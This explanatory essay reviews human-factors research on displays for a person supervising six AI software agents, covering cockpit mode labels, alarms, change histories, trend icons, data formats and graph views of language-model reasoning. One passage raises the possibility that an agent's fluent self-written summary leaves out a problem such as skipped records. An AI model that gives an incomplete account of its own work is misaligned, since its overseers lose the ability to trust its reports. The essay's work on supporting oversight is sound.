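In the 2007 study, pilots who looked at a false label rarely recognised it as false. Each false label showed a mode that didn't belong in that part of the flight. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each one, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that it was wrong. However, the false labels had no effect on the aircraft, so checking the speed and altitude would not have revealed the error.

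The new cruising altitude was a better test because entering it affected the flight. The autopilot switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step. Four of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the label but took no action, and many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the nine either didn't register which mode it was or didn't know what it would do.

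A brighter label would mainly have helped the seven pilots who did not look at it. The nine who looked needed a label that explained the consequence, such as "will not descend until you reset". For agent E, "waiting" would similarly become "stopped until you approve the new package". These labels are longer, and nobody in the cockpit studies tested them, but they address the failure to understand a label, which colour can't fix.

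Adding a second person may help less than one would hope. Jarvis (2017) tracked both pilots' eyes in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot's average time on the primary flight reference fell from 213 seconds to 48. The monitoring pilot's fell too, from 59 seconds to 40, and both pilots spent more time on the navigation instrument. Jarvis concludes that two people can have the same gap in monitoring instead of covering for each other. Two supervisors watching the six agents could reduce this risk by dividing the agents between them, though each would then depend on the other to report anything important.

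### Colour, borders and warning icons

The simplest remedy is to make the change more conspicuous. A coloured border that suddenly appears around a value is easier to notice than one word replacing another. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) reports that a green border around mode changes led pilots to look at them more and lowered the workload they felt. The labels could also be moved. *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes* (Li, White and colleagues) used a 747 simulator to compare the usual labels with labels on the glareshield, the ledge below the windscreen. Either change should make pilots more likely to look, but neither shows what the mode will do.

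A border that disappears after a few seconds doesn't help a supervisor who was away from the screen. If the border stays until she acknowledges it, she will find it when she returns, but old borders will accumulate and make new ones harder to notice. A reasonable compromise is to keep the border only for changes that require a response from her. Agent C's request would stay highlighted, while agent A's move from one test to the next would get a brief flash or nothing.

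*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested warning icons in a situation closer to that of the six agents. Participants watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to veer 15 degrees off its path. If nobody redirected it within six seconds, it either recovered by itself or stopped. In half the sessions, an orange icon appeared beside the straying robot's name in a list. In the other half, participants had to spot the deviation on the map, although a red triangle still appeared once a robot had stopped.

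The researchers analysed data from 21 people, mostly students. With six robots, the median number of complete stops was two without the orange icon and zero with it. People also reacted to straying robots about two seconds faster with the icon. With three robots, they reacted about one second faster with the icon, and the number of stops did not differ reliably. This fits the idea that warnings matter more when there are more places to look.

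Without the icon, people watching six robots also left more of them to recover on their own (a median of 18% of cases, against none in the other conditions). Bahodi and colleagues connect this with how willing people were to let the robots act autonomously. But the participants' slower reactions make it a serious possibility that they noticed the problems too late to intervene. A log of agent supervision would be ambiguous in the same way, because a supervisor who left an agent alone may have trusted it or may never have seen the problem.

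The experiment's conditions favoured warnings. The simulation determined when a robot strayed, so the icon was free of the missed faults and false alarms of a real detector. Each session lasted two and a half minutes, too short for people to lose much vigilance. With real agents, problems would be rarer and people would have to watch for much longer.

### Fixed tiles and scrolling lists

Control rooms have traditionally used alarm tiles, small labelled windows in fixed positions that light up when something goes wrong. Many computer displays instead use a message list, where each new message pushes the older ones down.

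A list can show the wording and order of events, which a tile can't, but an important message can scroll out of sight. If each of the six agents adds a message every 12 seconds, the list grows by one message every two seconds. A list that shows ten messages at a time would display each one for 20 seconds. Routine reports of passing tests would soon push agent C's request to delete files off the screen. A tile for "C needs permission" would stay lit until somebody dealt with the request.

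Tiles fail in other ways. Someone has to decide in advance which conditions get a tile, so no tile lights up for an unforeseen problem. Tiles also take up room: at four per agent, six agents need 24, which is manageable, but sixty need 240. In a serious failure, when dozens light up within seconds, the supervisor can see that a great deal is wrong but not what happened first.

For the six agents, it makes sense to use both formats, with a tile for each unresolved condition and a list behind it for the details. This suggestion is based on how the formats work, not on an experiment. A fair test would send the same alarms to both displays and include both a flood of alarms and a quiet period with a single alarm.

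### Sound

Sounds reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, and people respond faster to sounds than to visual signals in basic laboratory tasks. An audible alert might therefore work better than a visual one whenever the supervisor's eyes are busy.

Kancler, Arbuckle and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborator Support*, tested this with ten people in a simulated command centre. A large screen showed the flights of three drones, and a smaller one showed critical measurements for each drone. In different sessions, participants received a sound, a visual signal, both or neither as a prompt to switch their attention between the screens. They responded faster with any prompt than with none, but response speed did not differ among the three kinds of prompt. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The participants also sat in front of both screens, so the study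 did not test sound when the supervisor has turned away or left her desk, which is when it should help most.

In a second experiment from the same project, participants had to report important events to another operator. They were faster and more accurate when they spoke than when they wrote by hand or used a chat window. This supports speaking to a colleague about an urgent problem, but it is not evidence that a synthetic voice would work better than a written alert.

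People can miss a warning sound even when it is loud and its meaning is plain. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while the warning system called out "terrain, terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds. The pilots, who were under extreme stress, seemed unaware of the warning. In an ordinary office, the greater danger is that supervisors stop responding to a sound they hear too often.

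A tone also carries little information. If all six agents use the same one, the supervisor still has to look to see which agent needs attention. Six different tones would solve this only if she learned them all. I would reserve sound for the few events that can't wait for her next look at the panel, such as an error in agent D while it is copying customer records. The panel would highlight the agent as the tone plays.

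### Returning after an absence

All of these signals work best on someone who is there when the change occurs. A supervisor who comes back after 20 minutes has missed every flash and tone. She has to remember what she was doing before she left and also find out what changed while the agents kept working.

Instant replay, which plays back the missed period at high speed, seems a natural way to show supervisors what happened. The researchers who developed the CHEX (Change History Explicit) tool compared it with instant replay in a naval warfare task in which people monitored a busy airspace. CHEX automatically detects important changes and lists them in a sortable table. Selecting a change in the table highlights the aircraft on the map, and selecting an aircraft highlights its changes in the table.

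The results strongly favoured the change history over the replay. In an earlier experiment, people using CHEX also identified changes much faster and more reliably than people who relied on their own observation. They did better than people with simpler automatic alerts as well, which tended to distract users and clutter the display.

Replay probably did poorly because it presents the missed changes in the form that causes change blindness. They happen quickly and at different places on the screen, and the viewer has to be looking at the right place to see each one. Replay also takes time. At ten times normal speed, 20 minutes of activity take two minutes to watch, and the situation keeps changing meanwhile. A table lets the supervisor read the changes in any order and go straight to the one that matters.

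For the six agents, a change history might look like this after an absence from 10:00 to 10:20.

| Time | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | A | Running login tests | Finished, all tests passed |
| 10:07 | D | Copying customer records | Stopped, connection lost |
| 10:08 | D | Stopped, connection lost | Copying customer records |
| 10:15 | B | Editing payment code | Running payment tests |

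Agent D shows why such a table is useful. The ordinary panel shows "copying records", exactly as it did when the supervisor left, so she couldn't detect the interruption from it even if she remembered all the old values perfectly. The history shows the interruption, so she knows to check whether D copied some records twice. In a replay at ten times normal speed, the stop would last a few seconds at most, and she could easily miss it while looking at another agent.

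The table omits agent C because nothing about C has changed, but C has now been waiting for at least 20 minutes. A change history therefore needs to sit beside a list of unresolved requests that shows how long each has been waiting. The history also shows only the changes that its detectors recognise. If agent D began to drop a column from the customer records without causing an error, the detectors might miss it, and an empty history would be falsely reassuring.

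Some designers have tried a timeline, which shows the order of events without making the supervisor watch them all. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes an interactive timeline on a side screen for people who supervise teams in time-critical work. A timeline should make it easier to see that two events happened close together, such as agent D losing its connection just after agent E changed a network setting. A table is probably enough for a simple count of what changed.

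### Trends across many systems

As the number of agents grows, a supervisor would ideally notice problems before they become urgent. One simple way to estimate how many machines a person can handle is the fan-out model. It uses the neglect time, meaning how long a machine can work unattended, and the interaction time, meaning how long the person needs to deal with it:

maximum number = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time).

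If each agent runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can supervise at most six. This assumes that the agents never need help at the same moment and that the supervisor can switch between them instantly. When later researchers included the time that vehicles spend waiting, partly because the operator has to regain situation awareness, the number that one person could manage fell by 36% to 67%. A similar reduction would lower the maximum from six agents to about two to four.

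Early warnings could spread the work out, but most status displays show only current values. A traffic-light scheme colours a value yellow or red once it crosses a limit, so a value that is recovering looks the same as one that is getting worse. The time left before a steadily changing value reaches its limit is

time left = (limit − current value) ÷ rate of change.

Suppose the limit is 95. A value of 85 that rises by 1 a minute will reach it in ten minutes, while a value of 65 that rises by 6 a minute will reach it in five. A display that shows only current values makes the first look more urgent.

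One way to make changes noticeable is the Trendicon, an icon that combines a value with its recent trend. A bar shows how far the value is from normal, the icon's shape shows which way it is heading, small trails behind the icon show how fast, and a bold outline means the value is getting worse. Its designers, who had a patent pending, first tested it on people monitoring changing displays. With Trendicons, people detected most problems before they became critical, whereas with plain numbers or ordinary trend graphs they mostly reacted afterwards. The designers estimated that Trendicons let people anticipate problems across about five times as many indicators.

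Their second experiment is more informative about why this worked. Twenty-four students acted as supervisors of robot vacuum cleaners, using still displays of 24 indicators, each showing one robot's energy use. They had to find the robot currently closest to a limit and the one that would reach a limit next, and rank the next three. Answers were again more accurate with trendicons than with ordinary graphs.

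The designers also improved the graphs by adding a bar for the current deviation, fading the older history, and shading each indicator darker the sooner a calculation predicted it would cross a limit. The improved graphs beat the ordinary ones on speed and accuracy in every task, and they matched or surpassed the original Trendicons on many measures. Adding the same predictive shading to the Trendicons improved them too. People were then faster at identifying which robot would reach a limit next with the shaded Trendicons than with the improved graphs, and no less accurate. The icons themselves helped somewhat when time was short, but much of the benefit came from giving people a prediction they would otherwise have had to work out.

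That prediction was easy to get right because it fitted a straight line through the last ten values, and the designers had made the emerging problems worsen at a constant rate. They also used a straight line to decide which answers were correct. Real problems often accelerate, level off or appear without warning. For software agents, a trend display might suit error counts, spending or the time since an agent last made progress. It can't warn that an agent is about to delete the wrong file, because no measurement rises gradually beforehand.

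### Learning when to alert

A fixed rule, such as highlighting every critical event for five seconds, does not account for what the supervisor already knows. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) try to do so for a person overseeing four delivery drones. The screen shows eight values for each drone, such as battery level and whether its rotors work, or 32 in total. The software learns by trial and error which actions lead to the lowest penalty over time, a method called reinforcement learning.

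At each step, the penalty is

sum of (importance × gap between actual and believed value) + 500 × number of highlights.

The first part measures how wrong the supervisor's beliefs about the drones are, and the second is the penalty for distracting her. A rotor's value is 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, and its importance is 100. Each step that she is unaware of a failed rotor adds a penalty of 100, while highlighting the rotor for one step adds 500. A highlight is therefore worthwhile only if it is likely to save her more than five steps of being wrong. If the highlighting penalty is too high, the software leaves out highlights she needs, and if it is too low, the screen fills with highlights.

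The drones and the supervisor were both simulated, though the software that predicted where the supervisor would look drew on recordings of real people's gaze in the same kind of task. Klößner and colleagues inspected examples from the trained system and found that it often highlighted critical events, such as a rotor failure, but sometimes missed cases where a highlight would probably have helped. They suggest that the system could outperform fixed rules, but they have not yet tested this with people.

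In one example, a drone was in dangerous wind and a faulty rotor had just recovered. The software highlighted the rotor. After the simulated supervisor looked at the wind reading and then at the rotor, the software removed the highlight and gave no alert about the wind, which was still dangerous. The software treated her as fully informed because the simulation updates her knowledge of a value as soon as she looks at it.

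The cockpit evidence contradicts this assumption. Nine pilots looked at the mode that would stop their aircraft descending and did nothing. If the simulated supervisor sometimes looked without understanding, the software might learn to keep a highlight on until she acted. That would be safer when a rotor fails, but the software would also keep highlighting problems that she understood and had sensibly decided to leave alone.

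## Choosing a graph, table, icon or written summary for a decision

A supervisor who notices that agent B's errors are climbing can pause it, restart it or leave it alone, and her choice may depend partly on how the display presents the errors. The best evidence comes from doctors, nurses and managers who made decisions from the same data in different formats. Most worked on invented or past cases, and none supervised an AI agent, although in one recent experiment about half of the managers got their data from a chatbot.

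### Matching the format to the question

Early experiments comparing graphs with tables gave contradictory results. In 1991 the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed an explanation called cognitive fit, which holds that a format helps when it matches the mental operation the task requires. Graphs suit spatial tasks, such as seeing whether something is rising, and tables suit symbolic tasks, such as reading off an exact value. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* quotes Vessey as saying that a reader whose format matches the task does not need to "transform the mental representation" before solving the problem. Without a match, the reader has to turn digits into an imagined slope, or the height of a line into a number, and can make mistakes doing so.

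Suppose that on another morning the six agents make these numbers of errors, where each column covers the hour starting at the time shown.

| Agent | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To find out how many errors agent B made between 10 and 11 o'clock, a supervisor using a table finds the row and column and reads 7. On a line graph of the same numbers, she has to pick out B's line from among six, find 10 o'clock on the bottom axis, go up to the line and then across to the scale. If the scale is marked only at 0, 5 and 10, she can't tell whether the answer is 6, 7 or 8.

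The graph is better for finding which agent's errors are rising. With the table, she has to compare each count with the next, which takes three comparisons per agent and 18 in total. On the graph, she sees one line climbing and five that are roughly level. She can also see that although B and E both made nine errors in the last hour, E has been making eight or nine all morning, while B started at two.

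The format she needs therefore depends on the decision. If her team pauses any agent that makes more than eight errors in an hour, she needs only the latest count, and she should pause both B and E. If she is choosing which agent to investigate first, she needs the trend, which suggests that something has recently gone wrong with B.

In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) had people use a graph and a table of a year's bank deposits and withdrawals for either a spatial or a textual task. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces the graph and table. Vessey and Galletta advised designers to work out which tasks people face and to support those. They expected that giving managers the displays they wanted would do little to improve speed or accuracy.

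Other researchers have extended the theory to maps. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, people decided faster and more accurately with a map than with a table when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. Whether a pause in agent E's work will hold up agent B also depends on connections, so a diagram of which agents share files may help a supervisor judge this better than a table would. This is only an analogy, because sharing files is different from being next to each other on a map.

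In *The design and evaluation of a graphical display for laboratory data*, 12 physicians talked aloud while they assessed the laboratory results of four intensive-care patients, using both a new graph display and an ordinary table. They took 3.6 minutes with the graphs and 4.4 with the tables, but 37% of their interpretations did not match between the two formats. The graphs were more useful for trends that had no visual cue in the tables, while slightly abnormal values were easier to spot in the tables. This is roughly what cognitive fit predicts. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, though, since a doctor can read the same table differently on two occasions.

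Cognitive fit theory is harder to apply to a decision that requires several operations. Before pausing agent D while it copies customer records, a supervisor might want an exact value (how many records remain), a trend (whether the copying is slowing down) and a connection (which other agents need the database). Each suits a different format. A theorist who chooses the most important operation after seeing the results could also make the theory fit almost any of them. Cognitive fit is a good guide for simple questions, but designers need to test displays on the whole decision when the consequences are serious.

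### The same trial data in four formats

Doctors who run clinical trials often look at the results informally before the planned analyses. If one treatment is already clearly better, it is usually unethical to keep giving patients the other. Elting, Martin and colleagues studied the decision to stop or continue a trial with 34 physicians who were running trials at a cancer centre in Houston (*Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, 1999).

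Each physician saw trial results as a table, a pie chart, a stacked bar graph and an icon display with one block per patient. For each display, the physician decided whether to stop the trial for an unplanned statistical analysis or enrol more patients. The researchers told the physicians that the four trials were unrelated, but all four displays used the same data. The data covered 110 hypothetical patients, with response rates of 88% on one treatment and 62% on the other. The researchers varied the treatment labels, so sometimes the conventional treatment was better and sometimes the new one. They always counted stopping as the correct decision.

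| Format | Correct decisions | Average time | Physicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | 82% | 37 seconds | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 35 seconds | 21 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 36 seconds | 5 |
| Bar graph | 56% | 34 seconds | 8 |

The paper's abstract gives 43% for bar graphs, but its results section gives 56%. The lower figure must be a mistake, because no whole number of physicians out of 34 comes to 43%.

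None of the physicians remarked that the displays showed the same data, and six volunteered that the data differed too much for the displays to be meaningfully compared. Nobody preferred the icons, and eight physicians expressed considerable contempt for them. Asking the physicians which display they preferred would therefore have led to a different choice than testing their decisions with each one.

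The differences among the four formats were larger than chance would usually produce (P = 0.03), but the gap between icons and tables was not (P = 0.17). Walker (1999), in *Influence of data display formats on decisions to stop clinical trials*, objected that the abstract implied icons had beaten tables. Elting and colleagues defended the overall result in their reply but agreed that the study was too small to settle comparisons between pairs of formats. The evidence that icons beat pie charts and bar graphs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat tables, though it comes from the same small study.

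The choice of numbers in the table had a larger effect than the choice of format. Of the physicians who saw a table of failure rates, 93% decided to stop, compared with 47% of those who saw a table of response rates. The table of failure rates did at least as well as the icons. Showing failures may have helped the icons, but the pie charts and bar graphs also showed failures and did badly.

Elting and colleagues attribute the effect of failure rates to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Relative size may also have contributed, since response rates of 88% and 62% differ by a factor of 1.4, while the corresponding failure rates, 12% and 38%, differ by a factor of more than 3. Similarly, a small drop in an agent's test pass rate, from 98% to 94%, triples its failure rate from 2% to 6%.

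This doesn't establish that supervisors should always see failures. Stopping was always correct in the experiment, so it could count hits but not false alarms, and the failure rates may simply have made physicians more willing to stop. Elting and colleagues acknowledged that icons might encourage overreaction to unimportant differences, but they could not examine this. They also noted that some physicians may have had a sensible reason to continue, since it is usually unwise to stop a trial after a single look at the data. A similar test for agents would need some cases where the agent should continue and others where it should stop.

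### Graphs against written summaries in intensive care

In neonatal intensive care, monitors continuously record a baby's heart rate, oxygen, temperature and blood pressure, and staff usually see the readings as line graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) compared these graphs with written summaries. Forty doctors and nurses looked at medical scenarios, half shown as graphs and half as text written by two experts, and chose actions from a list of 18. They chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and took no longer, although most said they preferred the graphs.

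A follow-up experiment by van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, added summaries written by a computer program. Thirty-five staff from one Edinburgh unit each saw records from 24 past cases, eight in each format, and had up to three minutes per case. Each record covered about 45 minutes. The score for a case was

score = share of appropriate actions chosen − share of inappropriate actions chosen.

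If two of the actions were appropriate and 13 were not, someone who chose one appropriate action and two inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35. Someone who chose all 15 would score zero.

The average score was 0.39 with the human summaries, 0.34 with the computer summaries and 0.33 with the graphs. In direct comparisons, the human summaries were reliably better than either alternative. The difference across all three formats was not quite statistically significant in the overall test (P = 0.06), but it was clearly significant in a second analysis that compared results case by case. The average time to the first appropriate action was between 73 and 79 seconds, with no reliable difference between formats.

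The human summaries helped people find more of the appropriate actions, but did not reliably change the proportion of chosen actions that were appropriate. If the same were true for agents, a good summary might remind a supervisor to check a backup as well as restart the agent, but wouldn't necessarily stop her from taking an unnecessary step.

The people who wrote the summaries in these experiments had already done some of the readers' work, so the results don't show that text is a better format than graphs. The writers concentrated on obvious changes and left out false readings, such as the sudden drop to zero that can appear when a probe falls off a baby. Anyone reading the graphs had to recognise the false readings for themselves. The writers avoided clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked their drafts for it, but they still had to judge which changes mattered enough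 to include.

The three clinicians who wrote the summaries also decided which actions were appropriate. If they thought a baby's falling temperature was important, they would probably have both mentioned it in the summary and counted warming the baby as correct. This could have given the human summaries an advantage unrelated to being text.

The computer summaries help to separate the effect of using text from the effect of selecting what to include. They were also text, and the program also tried to remove false readings, yet people did no better with them than with graphs. The difference between human and computer text (0.05) was almost as large as the difference between human text and graphs (0.06). Putting the data into words was therefore not enough. The human summaries were longer, told a more coherent story and tended to group related measurements together. Several participants found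 the computer's descriptions "awkward" or "inconsistent".

A fairer test of format would also graph the information the experts selected, with the false readings removed and the important changes marked. The event markers under the researchers' graphs already covered only the events that the human summaries mentioned, but the lines still contained the false readings.

Today's language models write much more fluently than that program did, so awkward wording should be less of a problem in summaries of agents' work. Choosing what to include is still a problem. A fluent paragraph about agent D's morning could leave out that D skipped 40 customer records, and a supervisor who reads only the paragraph has no way to notice. If D wrote the paragraph, she is also relying on the system she is supposed to be checking.

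A format that improves decisions in a quiet room may make no difference at work. In *A randomized, controlled trial of computerized physiologic trend monitoring*, Cunningham, Deere and colleagues (1998) tested whether trend displays improved the health of newborns admitted over almost three years to a unit with 12 intensive-care cots. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that trend displays do not necessarily improve patients' health. However, a baby's health depends on much besides the display, so a trial like this could miss a small improvement in decisions.

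### Combining several measurements in one picture

Some decisions depend on a pattern across several measurements. During an operation, for example, falling blood pressure together with a rising heart rate can mean the patient is losing blood, while either change alone has many other possible causes. An anaesthetist who sees separate numbers has to combine them mentally. An integrated display does some of this work by drawing the measurements as a single shape.

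Researchers developed one version for intensive care, a polygon with one corner for each measurement, all on the same scale. If designers set the scale so that normal values produce a regular polygon, blood loss would pull one corner in and push another out. Staff could learn to recognise that shape without reading each value. This is another example of cognitive fit, because the person has to judge a combination of measurements and the polygon shows that combination directly.

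Umananth and Vessey (1991), in *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, tested schematic faces, a more unusual integrated format in which features such as the mouth and eyes vary with the data. When people had more information, they performed better with faces than with graphs or tables, and performance with graphs and tables did not differ significantly. This result may not apply to polygons, because people have a lifetime of practice at reading faces. The study was also about general decision-making, not anaesthesia.

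A polygon for a software agent might have corners for errors per hour, spending, time since the last progress and number of files changed. An agent stuck in a loop would have a distinctive shape, with high spending and a long time without progress but few changed files. Normal values would be hard to define. Doctors know roughly what a healthy heart rate is, but changing 40 files may be routine when agent E is upgrading a library and alarming when agent F is writing release notes. The designer would need a different scale for each kind of task, so the same shape would stand for different numbers on different agents.

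Even with good scales, the polygon would mainly help the supervisor decide which agent to look at. She would still need the file names to decide whether agent C may delete old test files.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A supervisor could ask a chatbot which agent needs attention instead of studying a dashboard. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an online experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. One group used a dashboard with charts and filters, and the other used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both groups had access to the same year of simulated factory data.

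Each manager did three tasks, always in the same order. In the first, they identified the day in May when the factory had used the most energy. In the second, they compared how long cutting machines sat idle and how much energy they used while idle, then chose the best and second-best machine for an automatic power-down feature. In the third, they assigned maintenance, process and quality crews to three machines, which had to be from different families. The third task required 16 kinds of information, compared with three for the first.

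| Task | Accuracy (chatbot / dashboard) | Time in seconds (chatbot / dashboard) | Extra workload with the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the peak day | 93% / 86% | 81 / 118 | 1.74 |
| Choose two machines | 87% / 83% | 209 / 181 | 0.91 |
| Assign three crews | 47% / 50% | 380 / 339 | 0.78 |

Accuracy here means how close an answer came to the best one under the researchers' scoring formula. For the two harder tasks, other answers could also have been reasonable. The managers rated their own workload in a questionnaire. The last column gives the difference in these ratings between the two groups on the statistical model's scale, where zero would mean both groups found the task equally demanding.

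Across all three tasks, the groups did not differ reliably in accuracy or speed. The chatbot group was clearly faster on the first task. The dashboard group was faster on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance. The chatbot group was also more accurate on the first task in the main analysis, but not in a secondary check. Between the first and third tasks, however, both accuracy and speed shifted significantly in favour of the dashboard group.

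Managers using the chatbot found the hardest task less demanding, even though they were no more accurate and no faster. Figliè and colleagues write that the chatbot's workload advantage "disappeared" as the tasks became more complex, but their own estimate for the hardest task is still above zero (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.26). A supervisor who finds a decision easy therefore has only weak evidence that she has made it well.

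In the first task, managers took about 31% less time to find the highest of 31 daily totals when they used the chatbot. Cognitive fit doesn't easily explain this result, because a chart should make that kind of comparison easy. Managers were probably faster because the chatbot could do the comparison for them. Cognitive fit explains how well a display supports an operation that the reader performs, but a chatbot can perform the operation itself, so the reader only has to judge whether the answer is right.

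Figliè and colleagues suggest a possible reason why the chatbot's advantage shrank on the harder tasks. Managers had to weigh many values against each other, and a dashboard keeps those values in view, while a chatbot delivers them one message at a time, so the reader has to scroll back or remember them. But the hardest task always came last, so the managers may instead have become more familiar with the dashboard by then.

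The experiment may also have made the chatbot look faster than it would be in ordinary work. Of the 64 managers who used it, 29 pasted at least part of a task's wording into the chat, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the rest. A supervisor watching six agents rarely has a written question to paste. She has to realise that there is something to ask, because a chatbot that only answers questions won't alert her that agent D has stopped.

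The study gives only weak support for offering chatbots to people who struggle with charts. Managers who rated their own data skills lowest were 12 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot, but the researchers' planned comparison between managers with high and low ratings did not find a reliable effect. Self-ratings also may not measure how well someone reads a graph.

The managers were about equally willing to act on information from the chatbot alone and from the dashboard alone. Those with the chatbot were more willing to rely on its information if they could check it with another analytical tool. These are stated intentions from a new questionnaire, so they don't show whether the managers would actually have checked.

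People do not always rate an AI-based format highest. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people handled emergencies in a simulated chemical plant, with instructions on paper, on a screen or from an AI-based support system. The group with paper instructions and alarms ranked by priority rated its instructions slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs. These ratings do not show which group handled the emergencies best.

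Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two interfaces, so that the chatbot answers a question and opens the relevant view of the dashboard. For the six agents, a supervisor could ask whose errors are rising and get the answer "agent B, from two an hour to nine", with B's line highlighted on the graph. She could check the answer at a glance and would also see that agent E has been making eight or nine errors an hour all morning, which the answer didn't include. None of the managers used this combination, and switching between a chat and a graph could add work.

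## Showing an AI system's reasoning so that errors can be found

A supervisor can check a claim about error counts by looking at the counts. If agent C gives reasons for its request to delete the old test files, she has to judge whether those reasons are good. Language models give such reasons in step-by-step text that comes before or with an answer. This written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, usually appears as paragraphs. Several research groups have instead drawn it as a diagram and studied whether people then find more of the mistakes.

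The evidence here is more direct than the evidence on memory or cockpits, because most of it comes from people checking the output of recent language models. But they mostly checked puzzles and school mathematics, and none supervised an agent that could delete real files.

### One argument as a paragraph and as a graph

Suppose agent C justifies its request like this:

> The new tests cover every search function, so the old tests are redundant. No test run in the past month has used the old files, so nothing depends on them. It is therefore safe to delete them.

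A graph would put each statement in its own box, called a node, and draw an arrow, called a link, from each reason to the statement it supports.

| Node | Statement | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new tests cover every search function | Nothing |
| 2 | The old tests are redundant | Node 1 |
| 3 | No test run in the past month has used the old files | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing depends on the old files | Node 3 |
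| 5 | It is safe to delete the old files | Nodes 2 and 4 |

The graph makes it easy to see which nodes support which. Nothing in the argument supports nodes 1 and 3, so the supervisor has to check them by opening the new tests and the history of test runs. If she finds that the new tests leave out one search function, she can follow the arrows from node 1 and see that nodes 2 and 5 lose their support but node 4 does not. She could also work this out from the paragraph, but she would have to notice each "so" and "because" and decide what it connects.

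The weak point is the arrow from node 3 to node 4. A month without use doesn't show that nothing depends on the files, because a test that runs once a quarter might need them. The graph isolates this inference, which makes it easier to ask whether one reason is enough. But the paragraph keeps the exact wording, which reveals the mistake. Designers usually shorten the text in a node to make it fit. If they cut node 3 to "old files unused", the reader would no longer see "in the past month", and the inference would look sound.

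Neither format helps the supervisor much in noticing that a reason is missing. Agent C's reasoning doesn't cover whether anyone could restore the files, so the supervisor has to think of that question herself.

Most readers can keep the connections between five statements in mind. The number of pairs that might be connected is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2,

where n is the number of statements. That gives 10 pairs for this argument and 4,656 for one with 97 steps, a realistic length for current models. Long reasoning is therefore where a drawing has the most to offer, and also where it can become a tangle.

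### Finding mistakes in worked mathematics

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a clear advantage for graphs. They gave undergraduates at two American universities ten worked solutions to grade-school word problems, with a mistake planted in nine of the solutions. Each student saw all ten in one format, judged whether each was right, and identified the faulty step in any they judged wrong. The analysis covered 125 students.

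The baseline was plain text. The first interactive version split the text into highlighted blocks and showed them one at a time. The second turned the solution into lines resembling computer code, with a panel that tracked the value of each variable. The third was a graph in which the nodes were quantities and the links were calculations. For a bathroom ten 6-inch tiles wide, for example, the graph could link "10 tiles" and "6 inches" to a width of 60 inches.

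| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students with any of the interactive versions judged solutions more accurately and were better at locating the wrong step than students with plain text. Both results were statistically significant, but the differences in time between pairs of formats were not.

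It is less clear whether the graph itself caused the improvement. Unlike the plain text, all three interactive versions put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers, gave each variable its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps. The step-by-step text is a better comparison for the graph because it had these features without the drawing. Students who used it scored 7.1 points higher than those who used plain text, more than half of the graph's 12.1-point advantage. The remaining 5 points could be due to chance, as could all the differences between the interactive versions. Well-arranged text might therefore give a supervisor much of the graph's benefit.

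The mix of right and wrong solutions creates another problem. Because nine of the ten were wrong,

accuracy = 0.9 × share of wrong solutions rejected + 0.1 × share of right solutions accepted.

A student who rejected every solution without reading it would score 90%, higher than the average for any format. A format could also raise the score just by making people more suspicious. In the invented example used earlier to explain d′, the icon display would score 88% with this mix of solutions and the text display 81%, even though people were somewhat worse at telling faulty work from sound work with the icons.

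The results for locating the wrong step are more convincing, because people can't identify that step just by being suspicious. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right 14% to 25% of the time. The gap between plain text and the graph was also larger on this measure, at 19 points.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between wrong and right solutions. They wanted every student to see all nine types of mistake, and including nine right solutions as well would have meant 18 questions and tired students. They could have kept to ten questions by showing each student five of the nine types and five right solutions, though they would then have had fewer answers about each type.

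The paper also likely contains a printing error, because it gives the same overall test statistic, H(3) = 13.12 with P = 0.004, for accuracy, for locating the wrong step and for time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The figure for time is the most doubtful, since the average times span only seven seconds while individual times typically varied by about 40 seconds. The findings that compare accuracy and error location with plain text don't depend on the repeated number, because those comparisons have their own statistics.

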